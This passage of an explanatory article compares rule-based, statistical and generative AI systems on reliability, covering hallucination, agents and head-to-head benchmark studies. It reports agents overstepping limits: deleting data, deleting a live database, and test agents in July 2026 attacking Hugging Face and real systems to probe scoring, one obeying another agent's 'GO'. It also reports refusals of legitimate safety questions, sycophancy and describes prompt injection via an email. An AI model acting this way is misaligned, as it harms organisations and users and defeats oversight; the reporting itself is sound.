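Retrieval is the most common remedy. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to use. This helps with rare facts, but the search can miss the right document, and the model can misread the passages. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and some questions deliberately contained false premises, so today's rate in ordinary use may be lower, but it is not zero. Vaquill mentions a lawyer who admitted in a 2026 federal appeal to having used CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw.

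Developers can also make a model abstain more often. The *Nature* paper tested a simple method in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and right ones from 37% to 34%. Most of the remaining errors are ones the model repeats, so asking again cannot reveal them.

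Stating the penalty in the question made all four models abstain more, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 and no consistency check, they all still scored below zero. A program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher.

A citation check looks up each reference in a database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that do this for court cases. The check would have exposed the *Mata* brief immediately. LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, gives an estimate of how much else it would catch. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors and would fail the lookup. False quotations made up 20%, and software can catch them only if it has the full text of the decision. Another 26% misdescribed real cases, and catching those generally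 takes a reader who understands the decision. The check also raises false alarms when a real but obscure source is missing from the database.

### Where generative models are dependable

Generative models are reliable for grammar, common phrasing and facts that appear often in their training text, so they rarely get a country's capital wrong. They have also overcome some well-known weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it received the word as a few multi-letter tokens, but a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted correctly.

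Generative models are most useful when the user supplies the source text and can check the output quickly. Examples include translating a letter, turning notes into a table and pulling dates out of a contract, where the facts are already in the prompt. The length of the source text still affects reliability. The best models added unsupported material to about 1% of summaries or fewer on an older test of short documents by the search company Vectara. When Vectara moved to longer and harder documents in late 2025, several leading models exceeded 10%.

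Suppose a pharmacist wants a list of the drugs and doses in a ten-page hospital record. She can require the model to quote the exact sentence behind each entry, and a few lines of ordinary code can confirm that the sentence appears in the record. An invented quotation will always fail this test. She still has to read each sentence to see whether it supports the entry, but that takes much less time than reading ten pages. The check does not catch omissions. If the model leaves out a blood thinner, every entry on the list will still match the record.

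## What goes wrong when a generative model follows instructions and acts through tools?

A pharmacist who asks a model for a list of drugs reads the answer before deciding what to do. Companies also use generative models as agents, which take actions through other software over many steps, often without anyone checking each action. Agents can hallucinate like any generative model, but they have other weaknesses because they take instructions in ordinary language and act on them.

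### The same request in other words

A rule engine uses only the inputs specified in its rules, so a spelling mistake in a patient's message cannot change the output of the neutropenia rule. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including typing errors and sentence order, and nothing in the calculation marks these as irrelevant. This is how a reworded instruction could lower GPT-4-turbo's sensitivity from 62% to 48% in the antibiotic study.

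*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many such effects. Early information can influence a model too much, and unrelated details can disrupt its reasoning. The survey traces some of these effects to similar biases in human writing and some to the design of the networks.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for example by adding typing errors or emotional language. The language models they tested then advised patients to manage the problem at home 7 to 9% more often.

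Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but it still affects many of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models five rewordings of each task. In separate tests, they made the agents' tools fail at random or return data in a different format. Most models handled the faulty tools and new formats well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. One possible reason is that an agent gets an error message when a tool breaks but no warning when it misreads an instruction.

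### Instructions hidden in the data

Well-written database software keeps commands apart from data. A programmer writes a command with a gap for a patient's name, and the software treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such gap, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that many applications join untrusted text directly to their instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider who writes part of that text changes what the model does.

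Suppose a clinic uses an agent to sort its email, and one message includes an instruction to forward all the others. A clerk would know that the sender has no right to give this order. A model trained to follow instructions in text has to work out from context which ones to follow. Developers label the parts of the prompt and train models to ignore orders found in documents, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey such orders.

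In August 2025, Anthropic reported that such attacks succeeded in 23.6% of its tests on an agent that operates a web browser, and in 11.2% after it added defences. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, tested against different attacks. This is a large improvement, but attackers can choose their targets and repeat their attempts. If the 1% rate held for an attack on 1,000 clinics, about ten would be compromised.

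### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Song and colleagues note that training a model on people's ratings passes the raters' biases on to the model. If raters sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, training rewards the model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested whether models would comply with requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. In one example, they told the models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match such names when asked directly, but the most compliant models wrote the misleading note every time. The models refused more often when the instructions allowed them to refuse and prompted them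 to recall the facts first.

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT supports the explanation based on ratings. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, and later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before mentioning her own diagnosis.

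### How errors add up over many steps

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a command line, and generates a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to generate its next request. The loop ends when the model generates a final answer or reaches a limit.

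If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

In real agent runs, errors are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In the two fields with labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

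This clustering alone does not make an error-free run less likely. Suppose an agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but each error makes the next step 12 times as likely to be wrong. The errors then fall in fewer runs, so about 40% of 100-step runs contain none, slightly more than the 37% above. The runs with errors contain more of them and may be harder to recover.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributed this to correlation between errors. The example suggests that correlation alone does not explain the drop. The error rate may also rise during a long task, because later steps depend on a larger number of previous results and the agent loses track of details.

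Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs with a mistake still succeeded. In the simple calculation, 63% of runs contain a mistake. If 30.5% of those recovered, total success would rise from 37% to 56%.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback from its environment. The software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because something in the environment, such as a failed test, exposed them. The computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though one agent had 468 building sites rejected before it had placed seven buildings. Agents did worse when no error message pointed to a remaining step.

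Asking the model to check its own work is a weak substitute for outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that self-checking does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison of three models, the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest 16.7%, perhaps because the strongest model's remaining errors were harder.

Agents can also ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, in which the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, later evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the figures cover only failed runs, they do not show how often agents correct themselves in general, and they also rely on annotation by a language model.

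The same paper describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A separate checker can help a lot if it catches errors early enough to fix them. Repairing half the errors in the 100-step example raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. But finding the errors is hard. The best of six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tried as judges found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

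Scout is a much smaller model trained specifically to find mistakes. Using it to choose the best of several runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. This method only works when the bad attempts can be discarded. A developer can run each attempt on a separate copy of a program, but the method can't be used for actions that are irreversible, such as a hospital drug order that a nurse has already carried out.

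### Measuring reliability separately from success

A success rate does not show how an agent behaves when conditions change, or how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured four other properties, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness covers changes such as rewording, and consistency covers repeated runs of the same task. Predictability includes calibration. Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a constraint, such as refunding the right amount, and how serious the breach is:

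safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 1% of its tasks.

Across the 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended tasks that required web searches and work with files. Newer models broke far fewer constraints and were better calibrated. On the open-ended tasks, however, their confidence was no better than older models' at separating successes from failures, which users need to decide which results to check.

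The study used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Imperfect agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. One could object that better models should solve the reliability problem by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

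### Doing the task in a way nobody authorised

An agent can also do a task competently but in a way nobody approved. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to find a patient the earliest possible appointment, and the agent cancels another patient's. The person who wrote the instruction did not think to forbid this. This is a new form of the qualification problem, which made it impossible to list every exception to an expert system's rules. MYCIN could only recommend treatments, but an agent with access to a calendar, email and a command line can take more kinds of action than anyone could review in advance. A more capable agent can also find more ways to reach its goal.

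Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A success rate can hide it completely. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the test counted the run as a success. Explicit prohibitions do not always prevent such damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

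### The incidents of July 2026

The largest known case began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could attack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

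According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

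The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had been given impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

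METR found many passages in the agents' reasoning where they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness by getting a model to follow instructions from a source that has no authority over it.

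OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

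Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

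The rates were about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI. They cannot be used to compare the models, because the tests and the models' internet access differed.

### Was it the model, the test or the organisation?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A model that attacks a real company under these conditions may be following its instructions as well as it can.

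This explains only part of what happened. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model continued. Mythos 5 also considered that it might be on the real internet, then again concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic says this model's behaviour fell short of what the company wants. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but one run is weak evidence of progress. Internet access was deliberate in AISI's tests, so an accidental connection cannot explain those actions.

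OpenAI gives more weight to the model. The company found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In OpenAI's own later test, the model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, which suggests that the setup mattered a great deal.

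OpenAI also had a chance to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

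Outsiders cannot yet tell how much each cause contributed. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The investigators could not run the main model, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. METR has called for deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take months.

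The evidence suggests that several causes combined. The weak isolation would have been harmless if the model had stopped at the limits of its task, and better isolation or an earlier response could have contained the model even though it did not stop. Better test environments alone may not be enough. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also developing new training to keep its models within their original task and permissions, even when they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive agents. The incident rates do not apply to a hospital's scheduling agent, which would normally run with safeguards and without orders to break into anything.

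## Which kind does better when they are given the same task?

Most tests cover only one kind of system, so their scores don't show which kind is better. A few studies have tested different kinds on the same cases, and no kind did best in all of them. Programs with hand-built medical knowledge had a small or uncertain lead in diagnosing difficult cases. Statistical models beat language models at predicting outcomes from hospital records. The best language model solved slightly more planning problems than the best conventional planner. Systems with similar scores often failed on different cases.

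### Thirty-six difficult patients

In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain, the diagnostic program from the 1980s, with the language models GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which they ran in March 2024. They used 36 real cases that doctors had found hard to diagnose. Definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy had established each diagnosis. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models had probably not seen them in training.

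DXplain holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and a vocabulary of more than 6,100 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results. It cannot read ordinary text, so three doctors marked the findings in each case description. Two researchers who did not know the diagnoses then entered the findings that at least two doctors had marked. The language models received the text itself. Each system produced a ranked list of diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was in the top 25.

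| System | Right diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | Right diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | Right diagnosis in the top five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. When laboratory results were included, DXplain's lead over GPT-4 was only three patients. The study also came from the laboratory that built DXplain.

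DXplain had help from doctors that the language models did not have, much as MYCIN had worked from tidy summaries. Its result depended on what the doctors chose to enter. In a sample of the cases, all three doctors marked 91% of the clinical findings, but they agreed on only 20% of the findings that at least one of them thought relevant to the diagnosis. When the researchers entered only relevant findings, DXplain listed the right diagnosis for 23 patients, the same number as GPT-4. This figure may be more realistic, because doctors currently use the program this way.

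DXplain missed the diagnosis in nine patients across all versions of the input, and Feldman and colleagues traced the misses to several causes. Some patients had a rare disease with vague findings such as fever, chills and anaemia, and DXplain ranks common diseases higher when many diseases fit the findings weakly. Its profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disease in which blood proteins clump in the cold, lacked an abnormal antibody that one patient had. Another patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted this long duration too heavily against the diagnosis. The description of a patient with bleeding around the brain was itself misleading, because it included none of the classic signs and mentioned a scan that showed no bleeding.

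The study did not analyse the language models' misses in the same way, but *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* analysed 928 of such models' wrong answers about patients with stomach and bowel symptoms. Missing medical knowledge accounted for at most 4% of the errors made by each of the three strongest models, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. They ignored an important clue in 39% to 73% of their errors and misinterpreted one in 19% to 55%. DXplain failed partly because its knowledge base had gaps and mistakes, whereas these models usually had the knowledge but applied it badly. Halfway through the cases, Gemini 1.5 also failed in a way that DXplain cannot. It replied that it was only a language model and could not respond, and it continued only after the researchers reworded the prompt.

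The language models found six of the nine patients DXplain missed, so the three systems together found 33 of 36. This total counts a success in any of eight lists: four from DXplain, with different selections of findings, and two from each language model. Eight lists of 25 contain up to 200 different suggestions, and almost any system would do better with that many attempts. A fair comparison with a single system would cut the combined list to 25 suggestions or give the single system eight attempts. A doctor would also have to work out which suggestion was right, and each wrong one could lead to needless tests. The systems did miss partly different patients, which is a good reason to study combinations.

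### Newer models and rarer diseases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases, revealing each case in stages. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed more than 80% of the time at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases worth considering early on. The paper makes a weaker claim, that failure rates for this step often exceeded 80%.

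The failure rate sounds worse than it is because an answer counted as a success only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. If a question has 15 options and a model has a 90% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, it gets all 15 right only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵) and fails the other 79%. A list of 25 diseases like DXplain's would almost always fail under this rule.

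Rao and colleagues' overall score also exaggerates differences between models. It measures the area of a five-sided chart, so a model that is 80% accurate at every stage scores 0.64, and one that is 88% accurate at every stage scores 0.77. The models' actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The researchers turned off optional reasoning settings and web search, so newer models may do better in ordinary use. The study included no expert system, so it cannot show whether language models have overtaken DXplain.

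A much larger comparison, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models and Exomiser on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. Exomiser ranks diseases by how well a patient's findings match disease profiles compiled by experts. It can also use genetic data, but the researchers left that out. Exomiser put the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It had the right diagnosis in its top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview.

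A gap of 12 percentage points on so many cases is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test favoured Exomiser. Its developers took part in the study, and the cases were lists of standard medical terms, which is the kind of input Exomiser needs. Someone would first have to convert real notes into those terms. The test also used o1-preview, a model from 2024.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4, a much newer model. On diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, its three configurations ranked the right diagnosis first in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Exomiser. The researchers' own program, which also matches findings to expert-written profiles, did so in 25.6%, though its lead over DeepSeek-V4 could be due to chance. The Exomiser result is not comparable with that of Reese and colleagues, because here the diseases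 were rarer and Exomiser ranked genes instead of diseases. Still, newer language models seem to have closed much of the gap.

### Predicting outcomes from hospital records

DXplain and Exomiser rely on knowledge that people wrote down. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 language models with 11 conventional statistical models on predicting deaths, readmissions and the length of hospital stays from hospital records. The language models could not beat the conventional ones, even with different prompts or additional training.

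Brown, Yan and colleagues reached a similar result in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models* (2025). They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, the method behind version 2 of the Epic sepsis model. The trees ranked patients more accurately and produced better-calibrated probabilities.

These language models are also old, and newer ones may be better. But general ability does not easily replace what a statistical model learns from a hospital's records of thousands of local patients with known outcomes, including how common each outcome is there. A language model has to estimate risk from one patient's record and its general training. The statistical model keeps this advantage only while the local data stay the same.

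### Planning problems

In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as delivering packages with several trucks. A formal description lists the objects and possible actions, with each action's conditions and effects. For example, a truck can drive from one city to another only if it is in the first city and a road connects them.

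A planning method is sound if every plan it returns is correct by the given specification, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program that never returns a plan is sound, because it never returns a wrong one, but it is not complete. A program that returns every possible sequence of actions is complete but not sound, because most of the sequences do not work.

A conventional planner uses only actions whose conditions hold, so its plans are correct if the software has no bugs. If it would eventually try every reachable situation, it will also find a plan whenever one exists, unless it runs out of time or memory first. This can happen even with small problems, since ten trucks that can each be in any of ten cities have ten billion possible arrangements. A language model generates a plan token by token, and nothing in this process guarantees that the plan is correct or that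 the model will find one when one exists.

A few years ago, several influential studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, but this changed quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested language models and conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per task, on 360 newly created tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner in the test, a competition winner called Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

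When the researchers also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks. The change makes no difference to a conventional planner, which uses only the tasks' formal structure.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
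| Floortile: paint floor tiles with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: move passengers by elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect and send data on another planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes through a maze | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The totals are close, but the results differ widely in most domains. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In the Spanner domain, for example, a worker walks down a one-way path and cannot return for a tool he left behind. Picking up every tool on the way solves every task, but a conventional planner has to discover through search that skipping a tool leads to a dead end.

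In Miconic, all three conventional planners solved every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine. The method for solving these tasks is also simple, but the plans can be very long, and one wrong step makes a plan invalid.

The random names had a larger effect on other language models. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 solved tasks and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so both seem to depend heavily on the meanings of words such as "truck". Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so similar problems in its training data may have helped it there. It never identified the other four but solved only seven fewer tasks across them, which suggests that it does not depend on recognising the puzzle.

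The 245 successes include only plans that passed VAL, a separate program that checks whether a plan is valid. Without such a checker, a user could receive an invalid plan that looks as good as a valid one, whereas a sound planner returns no plan when it fails.

The checker also makes it fair to pool results, unlike in diagnosis, because nobody has to sort good plans from bad ones by hand. Someone could run both systems and keep any plan that passes. This would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, which is the sum of the better result in each domain in the table.

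Conventional planners still need far less computing power. Each used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically took seconds on the tasks it solved. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan, because some of them can guarantee that no shorter one exists.

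### Driving in simulation

Driving software also has to plan, but other road users move while it does. The nuPlan benchmark tests this software on scenes from about 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. The software receives a map and the positions of nearby vehicles, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can recognise objects with cameras.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan to score planners in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan, so the planner has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

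The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre of the lane. It repeatedly simulates 15 options, combining five speeds with three sideways positions, and picks the one that scores best on safety, progress and comfort. It scored 92 to 93 out of 100 in the closed-loop tests but only 42 in the open-loop test. A small learned planner had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored only 50 to 54 in the closed-loop tests. The open-loop test therefore gave a higher score to the planner that was much worse at driving. A planner trained to copy people learns mostly from situations that good drivers get into, so its own small errors can take the car into situations its training data doesn't cover.

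By 2025, learned planners had nearly caught up with rule-based ones. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called CaRL by trial and error in simulation instead of having it copy people. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the planner's car, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored about 93 and 92. PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chooses among its options by criteria much like the benchmark's.

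Another learned planner, the Diffusion Planner (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), generates driving paths much as image generators produce images. On a set of difficult scenes, it scored 76 to PDM-Closed's 65 with recorded traffic, but 69 to PDM-Closed's 75 with reacting traffic. Other researchers had built this set from scenes where PDM-Closed did badly, so the Diffusion Planner's loss with reacting traffic is more surprising than its win.

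The rule-based planner PDM-Closed has no rule for changing lanes, so anyone who reads its rules can predict that it may get stuck behind a double-parked van. A learned planner's failures are harder to predict, but it can learn manoeuvres that nobody wrote down. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues added unusual scenes to the nuPlan benchmark, such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners they tested could handle these scenes safely, so high scores on ordinary traffic did little to predict how planners would perform in such cases.

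### Rules for dangerous cargo

The international code for shipping dangerous goods fills hundreds of pages and changes every two years. Many shipping companies use rule engines to check shipments against it, and people have also begun to ask language models about it. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested 13 language models on 1,678 questions about the code in April and May 2026. They did not test a rule engine, but they compared the models with people on 520 multiple-choice questions from a training course.

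Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.8% on these questions, GPT-5.5 scored 90.7% and people scored about 83.8%. The human figure is an estimate, because the training platform does not record scores below 75%. The people had just taken the course. Both the models and the people answered from memory, whereas a professional at work would look up the answer.

The results varied much more when the researchers asked for specific entries in the code's table of dangerous goods. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% overall and 100% on the main hazard class, but only 79.2% on the segregation group, which helps determine which goods must be kept apart. It scored 51.5% on the stowage code, which can require a container to be kept away from heat or living quarters. It could name the section of the code containing the answer only 36.8% of the time, so a user would often struggle to check its answers.

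Ship loaders need to know these weaker areas more than packers do. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting scored 82.3% on the packers' material and 70.8% on the ship loaders'. Its overall score of 75.5% just passed the course's 75% mark. Both Claude models in the test also refused to answer four legitimate safety questions, including some about pathogens and toxic gases.

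A rule engine can read a stowage code straight from the table, so it should be right every time if the table is current and the user enters the right substance. But someone has to update its rules with each revision of the code, as with XCON. Web search narrows the gap for language models. It raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on table entries from 32% to 82% but made no difference to the model's multiple-choice score.

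### What average scores hide

Two systems can have similar scores and still disagree on many cases. In the study of 36 patients, counting every version of the input, DXplain found 27 diagnoses and GPT-4 found 24. They disagreed on 11 patients, of whom DXplain alone diagnosed seven and GPT-4 alone diagnosed four. If neither system were better, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about which system is better, but stronger evidence that they miss different patients.

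Which system does better can also depend on how they are scored. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with Isabel Pro, which searches a curated medical database, on 201 cases, including the 36 from the DXplain study. GPT-4 had the right diagnosis in its top ten slightly more often, in 69% of cases compared with 65%. But Isabel Pro included the right diagnosis somewhere in its full list in 175 cases, compared with 164 for GPT-4. A doctor who reads only the first ten suggestions might prefer GPT-4, while one who wants to avoid overlooking a disease might prefer Isabel Pro.

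Averages can also stay steady while individual answers change. Bridges and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same prompts five times, and in each run the right diagnosis was in the top ten for 69% to 72% of patients. But between the first and second runs, the right diagnosis moved up the list for 64 patients and down for 58, in some cases by nearly 50 places. Isabel Pro gives the same list every time for the same input, which makes patterns in its errors easier to find, but running it again cannot correct them.

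Rare cases barely affect an average, in both training and testing. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The models ranked the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases of the less rare diseases, but in at most 4.6% of cases of the rarest ones. If only one patient in ten had one of the rarest diseases, a model with these rates would still score about 36% overall.

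Using only the model's most confident answers does not solve this problem. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases and doctors use a share *c* of its answers, the accuracy of those answers cannot exceed *p*/*c*. At 4.6% accuracy, the model is right in only 46 of 1,000 of the rarest cases. If doctors use the 100 most confident answers, at most 46 of them can be right, even with a perfect measure of confidence. The limit depends on the model's accuracy for the patients in question, so a hospital that wants help with rare diseases needs separate results for patients who have them.

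## Can a failure be noticed, traced and repaired?

All the systems compared so far gave some wrong answers. The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether anyone notices it and whether engineers can find and fix the cause. Rule-based, statistical and generative systems differ in both respects, even when they are equally accurate.

### Failures that look like normal output

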